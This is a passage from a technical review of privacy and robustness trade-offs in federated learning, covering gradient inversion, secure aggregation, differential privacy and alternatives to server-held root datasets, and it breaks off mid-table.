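Even if a root dataset harms nobody's privacy, such as one made of digits handwritten by employees, the server normally has to read each client's update to score it. The clients' privacy depends on how much the server can learn from an update and whether it can score updates without seeing them.

### What an update can reveal

In some networks the server can recover a training example exactly. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. If only one example $x$ in the client's batch activates a certain neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is $cx$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, for some number $c$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$. For instance, if the weight gradient is $(-0.10, -0.35)$ and the bias gradient is $-0.5$, the example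 must be $(0.2, 0.7)$.

Most neurons respond to several examples, so this trick recovers only part of a batch. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) extended it by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient. This leaves some neurons with only one remaining example, which the server can then recover. The table gives the share of each batch they recovered from a single training step. The network had random initial weights and two layers, the first with 1,000 neurons. The server only read the gradient and did not tamper with the model.

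| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Unusual examples came out first, because they activate neurons that few others in the batch do.

A server that tampers with the model can recover much more of the clients' data. In one version of the attack, the server sets the first layer's biases using a batch of data similar to the clients'. On handwritten characters from EMNIST, this raised the recovered share of a batch of 128 from 1.9% to 100%. A server that holds an auxiliary dataset to check clients' updates already has such a batch and could use it to recover their data.

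Modern image networks resist image reconstruction better, at least when the server doesn't alter the model. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the most common kind of attack, in which the server starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces the same gradient as the client's data. They gave the attacker updates computed on a single image, along with the correct label. Of five modern networks trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T produced an image with recognisable structure. The others produced faint colours or noise. Most of the team work at Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated-learning software, but they tried hard to strengthen the attack before reporting that it failed. Their conclusion does not cover exact methods like the one above, attackers who use an image generator, or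 servers that alter the model.

The server also chooses the network, and this choice can affect how much an update reveals even if the server changes nothing in secret. Many systems now fine-tune large models with LoRA, where clients train only a small set of added parameters, so the update contains less information. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), the server had clients train a few more parameters that record where each patch of an image belongs. Together with an image generator, this improved reconstructions of single CIFAR-10 images by 10.14 decibels, roughly a tenfold drop in squared pixel error. The extra parameters would look like an ordinary design choice to clients.

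Training for several steps before sending an update makes inversion harder, because the server sees only the start and end of the process. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy attacks, counts this as an advantage of FedAvg. The protection is only partial, since methods such as *NL-SME* (2025) are designed for updates from several steps. Clients in the main FLTrust experiments took one step per round, which is the easiest case for the attacker. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early rounds are also riskier than later ones.

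An update can reveal sensitive information even if the server cannot reconstruct the training examples. Perifanis and Pavlidis tried to reconstruct five drawings from an update in the sketch-recognition system on which they also tested FLTrust. The reconstructions were poor, with an average similarity of 0.130 on a scale where 1 is identical, but the server correctly identified all the labels, which in a medical system might be diagnoses.

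Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot affected by such risks, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's data-protection authority concluded that the model weights they exchanged might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project.

### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates. In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates.

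Suppose clients A, B and C have one-parameter updates of 4, 3 and −20. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negatives, so 99 means −1. A and B share the mask 57, A and C share 81, and B and C share 22.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +57 +81 | 42 |
| B | 3 | −57 +22 | 68 |
| C | −20 | −81 −22 | 77 |

The server adds 42, 68 and 77 to get 187, keeps 87, and reads it as −13, which is the correct sum of the updates.

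The server cannot tell that C's update is the outlier. If A had the update −20, C had 4, and their shared mask were 5 instead of 81, each client would still send the same number. Since the server receives the same numbers in both cases, no calculation it runs can give A a high score in one and C a high score in the other. A clean dataset doesn't help, because the sum contains no information about which client had which update.

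Real updates have many parameters, each with its own mask. The protection also depends on who colludes. If A and B told the server their updates, it could subtract them from the sum and recover C's update.

Even the sum can reveal training data. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, attacked a language model as an ordinary client. Each client sent the gradient from a single step. The attacker compared the shared model before and after a round to work out the average gradient, then subtracted its own part. It guessed sentences, checked them against the remaining gradient, and subtracted the contribution of those it confirmed, which made the next ones easier to find. It recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, with no false matches. Secure aggregation would not stop this, because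 the attack uses only the average gradient.

Aggregation did help in the sketch-recognition system. When Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the server only the combined update, its estimates of how many drawings each class had were 87.5% accurate with one client but 75.0% accurate with five or ten. Assuming that every class was equally common would have been 80.0% accurate. How much privacy a sum protects therefore depends on the model and the attack, but the sum always contains less information than the separate updates.

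### Computing a score without reading the update

A client can split its update into two parts, called shares, and send one to each of two servers. The shares add up to the update, but each one alone looks random. The servers can then calculate with the shares without either seeing the update.

FLTrust's trust score starts from the inner product of the client's update $g$ with the server update $g_0$. If both servers know $g_0$, they can compute this easily, because for shares $s_1$ and $s_2$

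$$\langle g, g_0\rangle = \langle s_1, g_0\rangle + \langle s_2, g_0\rangle$$

Suppose $g_0$ is $(3, 4)$ and the update is $(4, 3)$, which the client splits into $(10, -6)$ and $(-6, 9)$. Each server takes the inner product of its share with $g_0$. The first gets 6 and the second gets 18. These add up to 24, the inner product of $g_0$ and the full update, and neither server needed the other's share.

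The length of the update is harder:

$$\|g\|^2 = \|s_1\|^2 + \|s_2\|^2 + 2\langle s_1, s_2\rangle$$

The last term multiplies one server's share by the other's. In the example it is −228, and the total is $136 + 117 - 228 = 25$, so the length is 5. To calculate this term without revealing their shares to each other, the servers have to exchange messages for every parameter. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that additions and subtractions on shares add almost no overhead, while multiplications and comparisons add a lot. The table applies this to FLTrust.

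| Step | Work for the two servers |
|---|---|
| Inner product with the server update | Each works alone |
| Length of the update | One joint multiplication per parameter, then a joint square root |
| Trust score | A joint division and a comparison with zero |
| Weighted average, if the servers may see scores and lengths | Each works alone |
| Weighted average, if scores and lengths stay hidden | At least one joint multiplication per parameter for each client |

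Clients could avoid the square root and division by rescaling their own updates to the length of $g_0$ before splitting them. But a malicious client could skip this step and send a very long update, so the servers would still have to check the length. In related systems such as EIFFeL and RoFL, clients prove that their hidden updates satisfy a condition, such as a limit on length.

Zeno is much less suited to hidden updates. To measure the loss after applying an update, the servers would have to run the whole neural network with hidden parameters. Zeno++ avoids this by replacing the loss test with an inner product.

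### Existing systems, their costs and whom they trust

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) describes a two-server method that computes the same cosine similarity as FLTrust. One server holds the update with a random mask $r$ added, along with an encrypted copy of the mask. The other holds the decryption key. They find the length from

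$$\|g\|^2 = \|g+r\|^2 - 2\langle g+r, r\rangle + \|r\|^2$$

The first server computes $\|g+r\|^2$ directly and $\langle g+r, r\rangle$ in encrypted form, then sends both results to the second. The second server learns each update's length and its cosine similarity with a "standard" gradient, but not the update itself. The clients have to trust the servers not to collude, because together they could decrypt the mask and read every update.

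*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) adapts FLTrust to a network of clients with no central server. Its protocol, which is designed to work even if some participants break the rules, makes the root dataset public so that every client can compute the server update for itself. Clients therefore don't have to trust one party with the server update, but the root dataset can't contain private records, and attackers know exactly what the defence will compare their updates with.

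Other systems compute similar scores without a clean dataset. SecureDL, from *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (2024), has each client compare the models it receives with its own. The clients carry out the square roots and divisions jointly on shares. *MUDGUARD* (2022) compares clients' updates with each other and groups similar ones together. To save work, it keeps only the sign of each parameter. All updates then have the same length, and if two of them disagree on $k$ of $d$ signs, their cosine similarity is

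$$1 - \frac{2k}{d}$$

If two updates each have 100,000 parameters and their signs disagree on 40,000 of them, the cosine similarity of the signs is 0.2. Comparing signs takes one XOR operation per parameter, which servers can perform on secret shares without exchanging messages. The same method would work with a server update as the reference, though it gives tiny parameter changes as much influence as large ones.

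Scoring updates privately can take too long to be practical. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that a private version of FLAME, a defence that compares every pair of clients, took the servers 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for a single round. The test used only 32 clients and ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network with about 11 million parameters. At that rate, training for 1,000 rounds would take more than five months.

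The ABBR framework shrinks the hidden updates before comparing them. The two servers multiply each update by the same random matrix, which turns it into a vector with far fewer numbers while roughly preserving distances. Both servers know the matrix, so this step needs no joint multiplications. For 32 clients and distance errors between 10% and 30%, its formula requires roughly 300 to 2,300 numbers per update. ABBR uses these short vectors to filter the updates, then limits the magnitude of the accepted updates and averages the full versions. It uses no server data and assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude, and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

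FLTrust could benefit even more from this idea. Comparing 32 clients with each other takes 496 distance calculations, while comparing them with a known server update takes 32 inner products, which need no joint multiplications, and 32 lengths. Only the lengths would need the short vectors. With 1,000 numbers per short vector, the typical error in the length would be about 2%, and the servers would need about 1,000 joint multiplications per client instead of 11 million. However, they would have to draw the matrix after receiving the updates, because attackers who knew it in advance could escape rescaling by sending a very long update that looked short after the multiplication.

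### What the scores and the result give away

Hidden updates can still reveal private information if someone can choose what to compare them with. In a next-word model like Gboard's, an update raises a word's bias only if the client typed that word. A malicious server could replace its server update with a vector that is zero everywhere except at the bias for "diabetes". Any client with a positive score must have typed "diabetes". The server would learn this without seeing any update or breaking the cryptography.

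To prevent this, clients need some assurance that the server update comes from a fixed dataset. A public root dataset provides that assurance, since anyone can repeat the calculation. With a private dataset, the server would have to prove that it computed the update correctly.

The combined update can also reveal more about a single client than a plain average does. In the two-parameter FLTrust example, one client had 84% of the weight, so the combined update was mostly that client's own. A private version of FLTrust would still publish this combined update. Krum selects one client's update as its result, so hiding the individual updates would not protect that client.

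### How noise changes a cosine score

Clients can instead use local differential privacy, adding random noise to their updates before sending them. The server then scores the noisy updates as usual.

Suppose an update has length 1 and $d$ parameters, and the client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the original update and the server update. The noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and is nearly at right angles to the update, so the new score is approximately

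$$\frac{\cos\theta + \sigma\xi}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2 d}}$$

where $\xi$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 100,000 parameters and $\sigma = 0.01$, the denominator is $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$. The score shrinks to 0.30 of its original value, while its random error is only 0.003. A score of 0.5 becomes $0.151 \pm 0.003$.

FLTrust divides by the total trust, so shrinking every score by the same factor does not change the weights, but a fixed cut-off would need adjusting. The ratio of the score to its random error is $\cos\theta/\sigma$, which does not depend on the number of parameters, so cosine scores can remain useful under quite a lot of noise even in large models.

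However, this amount of noise gives a client almost no formal protection. Two updates of length 1 can differ by up to 2, so the privacy loss of one round, measured by zCDP, is $2/\sigma^2$. The table shows how increasing the noise affects a score of 0.5.

| $\sigma$ | Average noisy score | Random error | zCDP for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 200 |
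| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.22 |

The newer Gboard model had a figure of 0.215 for its entire training. To get close to that for even one round, a client would need to add so much noise that the random error would be about six times the score.

Protecting single records takes less noise. If a client averages the gradients of 500 examples, each limited to length 1, replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.004. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the privacy loss is 0.08 per round. The score would remain usable, but someone with hundreds of similar records would have much weaker protection than someone with only one.

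Noise also gives malicious clients an advantage, because they can skip adding it. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and every update has an original score of 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.01$, honest clients score 0.151 and malicious clients still score 0.5, so the malicious clients get 45% of the weight instead of 20%. Rescaling makes this worse, because it shortens the honest clients' noisy updates, leaving only 30% of each original update. The malicious clients then supply about 73% of the combined update, not counting noise.

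### Differential privacy as a defence

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) reports a similar effect. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor attack could become more successful than with no noise. The experiments did not use FLTrust or any other similarity score, so the advantage of skipping noise is not limited to defenses that use such scores.

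Differential privacy worked as a defence by itself when every client, including the attackers, added noise. It limits the length of each client's update, which prevents one client from dominating, and the noise can drown out what remains of a backdoor. Naseri and colleagues tested this on EMNIST with 2,400 clients, 1% of whom took part in each round, including one attacker. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

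| Defence | Backdoor success |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Limiting the length of updates | 37% |
| Limiting the length and adding a little noise | 16% |
| Local differential privacy | 10% |
| Central differential privacy | 6% |

In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise after combining the updates. The defences in the last two rows used a privacy parameter $\epsilon$ of 3 (lower values give stronger privacy) and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Small groups lost more accuracy, and when ten clients trained a model to recognise gender from photographs, it was only 57% accurate under central differential privacy with $\epsilon = 4.7$. The tests in the last two rows also had only one attacker among about 24 selected clients, whereas attackers made up 20% or more of the clients in most tests of FLTrust.

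Central noise doesn't affect the scores, because the server adds it after scoring the updates. But the server still reads every update, so this protects clients from outsiders and each other, but not from the server.

Server-side noise is also difficult to combine with FLTrust, because the server has to add enough to hide the largest change that one client could cause. In a plain average of 100 updates of the same length, replacing one update changes the result by at most 2% of that length. In FLTrust, if all the other clients have scores near zero, one client with a score of 1 can determine almost the entire result. Adding or removing that client could change the result by about 1.4 times the length of the server update, which is 70 times the maximum change in the plain average. The noise would have to grow in proportion unless the server limited each client's share of the weight.

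Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, found how accurate any such combination can be when the guarantee covers a client's entire dataset. Let $n$ be the number of clients, $f < n/2$ the number of malicious ones, and $G$ a measure of how much honest clients' gradients differ. For the worst strongly convex problem with curvature $\mu$, the expected squared distance from the best model is at least of order

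$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu^2} + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\mu^2\epsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability that the privacy guarantee fails. The first term is the cost of tolerating malicious clients, and more clients do not reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. The second is the cost of privacy. It grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients.

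With 100 clients, the privacy term is about 1,000 times the first term. This estimate ignores constants and assumes 100,000 parameters, 20% malicious clients, $\epsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Under the same assumptions, the two terms are equal at about 3,300 clients. User-level differential privacy is therefore much more realistic for a keyboard with millions of users than for a group of hospitals.

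Xiang and colleagues also designed an algorithm, ByzULDP, that matches this bound for strongly convex problems. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, and the server mixes in its own previous result before combining them, which limits how much any one client can change the outcome. Clients must trust the server because it receives their messages without noise. ByzULDP uses no auxiliary dataset, and the theorem does not cover a server that has one, so how much a clean sample could improve on the bound remains an open question.

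## Public, generated and third-party data as substitutes

A provider that cannot collect a sample of personal data could use public data, generate its own, borrow another organisation's, or do without server data. The choice depends on what information leaves the clients, whom they must trust, and how much robustness remains. FLTrust requires clients to send updates that the server can read, so they must trust it not to misuse them. But if the server's sample is clean and representative, FLTrust can protect the model even when most clients are malicious.

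### Public data

Using public data changes only where the server gets its examples. The server still reads every update, so the clients gain no privacy. The change benefits only the people who would otherwise have had to contribute records to the sample.

Public data work best when they resemble the clients' private data. Matching data are easy to find for photographs of everyday objects but hard to find for slides of a rare tumour. Forum posts can stand in for private messages, though people write differently to strangers than to their families. An imperfect match can still be useful. In the server-learning experiments by Mai and colleagues, photographs from another collection helped against crude attacks even though one class was missing.

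Public data can also raise privacy concerns. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) discuss models trained first on web data and then, with differential privacy, on sensitive data. They question whether such a model should be called private, since the guarantee does not cover the people in the web data. They also doubt that standard benchmarks show how well public data transfer to sensitive fields, which the web may represent poorly.

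Both objections apply to an auxiliary dataset, but the first applies less strongly. A provider can check the origin of 100 examples by hand, which is impossible for millions of web pages. If the provider uses the examples only to score updates, as FLTrust does, the finished model is also less likely to memorise them. The second objection is harder to answer, because tasks with sensitive data often have few public examples.

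### Building a dataset from the model's history

The server can also derive a dataset from the training run itself. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, do this with a method called SafeFL:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models into clusters, averages the largest cluster, and stores the resulting global model.
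2. It creates 100 synthetic examples with arbitrary starting values and labels.
3. It picks a stored model $w_a$ at random, trains it on the synthetic examples for 15 steps, and compares the result $\hat w$ with $w_{a+15}$, the global model from 15 rounds later.
4. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce $\|\hat w - w_{a+15}\|^2$, then repeats steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.
5. In every later round, it measures each client's loss on the finished dataset and rejects the clients whose losses look suspicious.

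The synthetic examples do not have to resemble real data. They only have to produce different losses for honest and malicious models.

SafeFL has two versions. SafeFL-CL clusters the losses and keeps the clients in the largest cluster. SafeFL-ML keeps the half of the clients with the lowest losses. The table compares SafeFL-CL with FLTrust on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients. In the rows with an attack, 30 of the clients are malicious. "Detection" is the share of clients that the server classified correctly. The distributed backdoor divides a trigger among several malicious clients.

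| Attack | Detection, FLTrust | Detection, SafeFL-CL | Accuracy, FLTrust | Accuracy, SafeFL-CL | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Backdoor success, SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 100% | 81% | 84% | – | – |
| Tuned to trimmed mean | 85% | 100% | 74% | 81% | – | – |
| Scaling | 75% | 100% | 62% | 79% | 45% | 3% |
| Distributed backdoor | 80% | 100% | 78% | 82% | 35% | 5% |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor | 76% | 98% | 49% | 83% | 20% | 3% |

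Under an adaptive attack, SafeFL-CL classified 95% of clients correctly and FLTrust 70%. A server that accepted every client would also have scored 70%, since 70 of the 100 clients were honest. Model accuracy and resistance to backdoors are fairer measures of FLTrust, which weights updates as well as rejecting them, and SafeFL-CL did better on both.

Some of the detection figures cannot be right as described. SafeFL-ML rejects half of the clients by design. If 70 of 100 clients are honest, it must reject at least 20 honest ones, so its detection rate cannot exceed 80% unless many losses are exactly equal, but Dou and colleagues report 89% to 95% on CIFAR-10. Without attackers, the limit is about 50%, but they report 94%. The paper's detection rates also match its two error rates only if the labels of the error rates are swapped. These problems do not directly affect SafeFL-CL, but they make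 the whole comparison less reliable.

The FLTrust baseline is also puzzling, because its backdoor success rate of 45% under the scaling attack is far above the 3% maximum that Cao and colleagues measured with 20% malicious clients. The two papers share an author, Minghong Fang, so a simple misunderstanding of FLTrust is less likely.

### Can the synthetic examples expose clients' data?

In a very simple model, the synthetic data can reveal an exact statistic. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the loss on a number $z$ is $(w-z)^2/2$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average gradient at $w = 0$ is $-5$, so the model moves to 0.5. One synthetic example produces the same step only if

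$$0.1z = 0.5$$

which gives $z = 5$, the average of the clients' numbers. If the selected cluster contained one client with one record, the synthetic example would be that record.

Many different datasets can produce similar training steps for a neural network, so the synthetic images need not resemble anyone's photographs. The images contain no more information about the clients than the global models the server computed them from. An ordinary FedAvg server could store those models and do the same calculation. SafeFL therefore collects no new information, but it may make existing information easier to read. Dou and colleagues acknowledge a privacy risk from storing and using the models.

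They suggest that clients add noise before sending their models. At the highest noise level they discuss, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, while SafeFL's reportedly stayed close to FedAvg's accuracy without noise. This is surprising when there are no attackers, because SafeFL averages the same noisy models as FedAvg, and sometimes fewer of them, which should leave more noise. A differential-privacy guarantee for the global models would also cover the synthetic data, because further calculations on those models cannot weaken the guarantee.

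A larger privacy problem is that the server needs each client's model throughout training, first to form the clusters and then to measure the losses. SafeFL removes the need for a personal sample but is no more compatible with secure aggregation than FLTrust.

### What if the early rounds are poisoned?

SafeFL relies on the clients in its largest cluster being honest before it has any dataset to check this. If malicious clients form the largest cluster, the stored models reflect their training, and the synthetic data will favour those clients in every later round.

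This could happen even without a malicious majority. Suppose 70 honest clients have varied data and 30 malicious clients send identical models. A server that divides the models into four clusters might split the honest clients into groups of 24, 23 and 23, leaving the 30 malicious clients as the largest group.

SafeFL-CL performed well in the main experiments, even though malicious clients attacked in every round, including the early ones. But it depended heavily on how the server formed the first clusters. SafeFL-CL uses K-means, which divides the models into a fixed number of groups. When Dou and colleagues replaced K-means with mean-shift, which looks for dense regions, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 95–100% to 72–83%.

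Better clustering cannot remove the need for an honest majority. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite digit labels, the synthetic dataset would be the same whichever group was honest, so the server could not use it to tell which group was malicious. The highest malicious share in the experiments was 40%, and Dou and colleagues consider larger shares impractical for an attacker.

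The dataset is also hard to keep secret. All clients receive every global model by default, so attackers can store the early ones and build a similar dataset. Before sending a malicious model, they could adjust it until its loss on that dataset looked ordinary. Their copy would differ from the server's because of random starting values and training choices, but both would be built to reproduce the same steps.

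### Expanding a few real records

Another approach starts with real records and generates more like them. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the server 1% of the original training data and have it generate another 4%. They test this on COMPAS, which contains criminal records, and Adult, which contains income information.

The server generates records with a Gaussian copula, a method that models each column's distribution separately from the relationships between columns. The server replaces each value with its rank, then converts the rank to a position on a bell curve. For example, an age higher than 84% of the others becomes 1, meaning one standard deviation above the mean. The server then measures the correlations between the converted columns, draws new rows with the same correlations, and converts them back to ages, incomes and other values.

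A copula can miss patterns that involve three or more columns. Suppose two risk factors occur independently, each in half of all patients, and a disease occurs when exactly one is present. Neither factor alone is correlated with the disease, so the copula generates all three columns independently, and half of the generated diagnoses are wrong.

Generated records cannot represent groups missing from the original sample. If the sample is 60 people, 1% of a 6,000-record dataset, generating 240 more records adds no information about anyone else. The extra records mainly smooth out irregularities in the small sample. The 60 people still have to share their data, and the generated records may repeat unusual values from it.

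GuardFed uses the enlarged dataset to check two things. It trains a reference model that gives different demographic groups a more equal role, then calculates each update's cosine similarity with the change needed to reach that model. It also measures a fairness gap $F_n$ for client $n$'s model. Among people whose true outcome is positive, this is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts that outcome. The trust score is

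$$\max(0,\cos\theta_n)\,e^{-\tau F_n}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the angle between the two updates and $\tau$ sets how strongly unfairness counts. With $\tau = 5$, a gap of 20 percentage points reduces the score by 63%. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold.

The table gives accuracy and the fairness gap on non-IID data when 20% of clients were malicious. Some of the malicious clients altered people's recorded race or gender, and others sent updates meant to reduce accuracy.

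| Data | Attack | FedAvg | Median | FLTrust | GuardFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 65.5%, gap 15.2 | 65.7%, gap 19.4 | 64.6%, gap 20.0 | 66.1%, gap 4.7 |
| COMPAS | Both kinds | 54.6%, gap 3.4 | 65.3%, gap 25.8 | 63.2%, gap 21.7 | 65.8%, gap 5.5 |
| Adult | None | 82.2%, gap 5.5 | 81.5%, gap 6.5 | 82.0%, gap 24.8 | 82.1%, gap 3.3 |
| Adult | Both kinds | 78.3%, gap 2.5 | 82.1%, gap 1.8 | 81.7%, gap 22.0 | 82.6%, gap 1.5 |

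FedAvg's small gaps under attack are misleading because a model that fails equally for everyone also has a small gap. Li and colleagues disregard the gap when accuracy is below 60% on COMPAS or 80% on Adult.

GuardFed greatly reduced unfairness on COMPAS. On Adult, the median did almost as well under this attack without any server data. GuardFed kept its accuracy within 1.5 percentage points when the share of malicious clients rose to 50%.

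Even without attackers, FLTrust's gap on Adult was 24.8 points, compared with 5.5 for FedAvg, although the two had almost the same accuracy. The experiment does not show whether FLTrust's weighting or its server data caused the larger gap.

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of server data. Under attack on Adult, GuardFed's gap fell from about 7 points with 4% of the data to about 1 point with 10%. They did not compare generated records with the same number of real ones, so it remains unclear how much using generated data worsens the results. They also did not test enlarged updates, which could dominate the average because GuardFed does not rescale the updates it accepts.

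### Generated images

Images need a different kind of generator from the copula, which suits tables. Morafah, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested their method, ClipFL, with validation images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step (*Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels*). Unlike a copula fitted to the server's own records, a generator trained elsewhere can supply examples of classes that the server lacks. If that generator learned from public web data, it can also bring back the privacy concerns about such data.

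ClipFL is designed for clients that label their data carelessly. In its first phase, the server tests clients' models on a clean validation set, averages only the most accurate ones, and counts how often each client falls outside that group. It then removes the clients with the highest counts, up to a fixed share of all clients, and continues with ordinary federated learning. In most tests, ClipFL identified clients with noisy labels with at least 80% accuracy.

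A deliberate attacker could get around this schedule by sending good updates during the first phase and attacking once the checks ended. ClipFL's results are therefore stronger evidence that it can find poor data than that it can resist malicious clients.

### Letting an outside auditor hold the data

An organisation that already holds suitable data could check the updates itself. FL-Auditor introduced this arrangement, and FL-OA, by Zhang and colleagues, develops it further. A round of FL-OA works as follows:

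1. The server sends the current model to the selected clients and the auditor.
2. The clients train on their own data and send their updates to the server. The auditor computes a reference update on its root dataset.
3. The server forwards the clients' updates to the auditor.
4. The auditor scores and rescales the updates, then returns the results to the server.
5. The server computes the weighted average.

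The server never sees the root dataset or the reference update, which protects the people in the sample from the server. The clients' privacy gets worse, because two organisations can now read their updates. Zhang and colleagues assume that legal rules and concern for its reputation will make the auditor perform the check honestly. A dishonest auditor could choose root data that favour certain clients, and the server would have no independent dataset to detect this.

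The server and auditor could instead receive secret shares of each update, so that neither could read it alone. The auditor would also have to keep its reference update private, so computing the scores would take more work than if both parties knew the reference update.

Moving the same check to another organisation should not by itself make it more accurate. The experiments largely support this for FL-Auditor. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with IID data, where the auditor's sample is balanced, so the comparison avoids the main problem with FL-OA's non-IID tests. In the attack columns, half the clients were malicious.

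| Method | No attack | Random noise | Neurotoxin | Focused-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 81.5% | 49.9% | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| FL-Auditor | 81.7% | 44.6% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| FL-OA | 85.8% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |

Neurotoxin alters only selected parameters, and focused-flip reverses the signs of half the parameters in an update.

FL-OA was about four points more accurate than FLTrust even without attackers, because it also changes how clients train. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that final accuracy therefore doesn't measure its defence alone. Under the Neurotoxin attack, FLTrust lost slightly less accuracy than FL-OA, 8.3 points compared with 9.5.

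FLTrust's large drop under random noise is hard to explain. The network had more than 20 million parameters, so a noise update with mean zero would typically have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0002$$

with the server update. If honest clients scored even 0.05, their updates would have over 200 times as much weight. FLTrust should therefore have almost ignored the noise. Either honest clients also received scores close to zero or there was a problem with the baseline.

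FL-OA's convergence theorem does not establish convergence. It has the same form as FLTrust's, and the factor that is supposed to shrink the bound each round is also always greater than 1, so the bound grows instead.

### Checking client samples inside protected hardware

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) introduces DiverseFL, a method that gives each client its own reference update. Before training begins, every client sends a small sample of its data to a trusted execution environment on the server. In each round, the environment computes an update from that sample and compares it with the update the client sent.

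This avoids the bias against unusual clients. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the children's hospital would pass because its own sample would produce a reference update close to the one it sent. The server would not need to know in advance that children were a separate group.

Raw data leave the client under this arrangement, although the hardware is supposed to keep them from the server's operator. Clients must trust the manufacturer, the program inside the hardware, and the hardware's protection against attempts to infer its contents from outside. If the server also receives readable updates, they remain exposed to gradient inversion.

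DiverseFL's reference updates are only as trustworthy as the samples clients submit. If someone takes over a phone after it has sent an honest sample, DiverseFL can detect that the phone's updates no longer match its reference. But a client that was malicious from the start could submit a sample with reversed labels and train on the same labels, so that its updates match. Some other check would have to catch the false labels. DiverseFL is therefore better suited to detecting devices that attackers take over later than fake accounts that attackers create.

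### Doing without server data

Clients can also test the model on their own data. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), a group of clients checks each new global model for unusual changes in the error rate for each class, then votes on whether the server should adopt it. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, the best version detected all the backdoor attacks tested, with a false-positive rate below 5%.

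Because the voters examine the combined model, this approach can work with secure aggregation. The server then learns the votes and the sum of the updates, but no individual client's update. The other substitutes here would need additional cryptography to hide individual updates from the server.

However, the voters may be malicious. Suppose the server picks ten voters at random and rejects a model if at least five object. If 20% of clients are malicious, they can force a rejection on their own about 3% of the time, and if 40% are malicious, about 37% of the time. They can also vote to accept a poisoned model.

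Rejecting a combined model also discards the honest clients' updates. If ten clients train in each round, about 90% of rounds contain no malicious client when 1% of clients are malicious, but only about 11% do when 20% are. Voting is therefore more practical against rare attacks than against a large group that attacks constantly. Voters without examples of the trigger may also miss a backdoor that leaves the error rates unchanged.

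*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) strengthens existing rules with a method called FoundationFL. After receiving the clients' updates, the server creates synthetic ones and applies the median or trimmed mean to the combined set. The method needs no auxiliary dataset or outside party, but the server still reads every client's update.

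Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server adds 50 synthetic updates. If the synthetic updates resemble honest ones, the malicious share falls from 30% to 20%. If the attackers trick the server into generating updates that resemble their own, 80 of the 150 updates are harmful and can control the median. Like SafeFL's synthetic examples, these updates contain no independent evidence about which clients are honest, so they cannot in general protect against a malicious majority.

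The table compares the options under their usual arrangements.

| Option | What leaves the client | Who must be trusted | What robustness survives |
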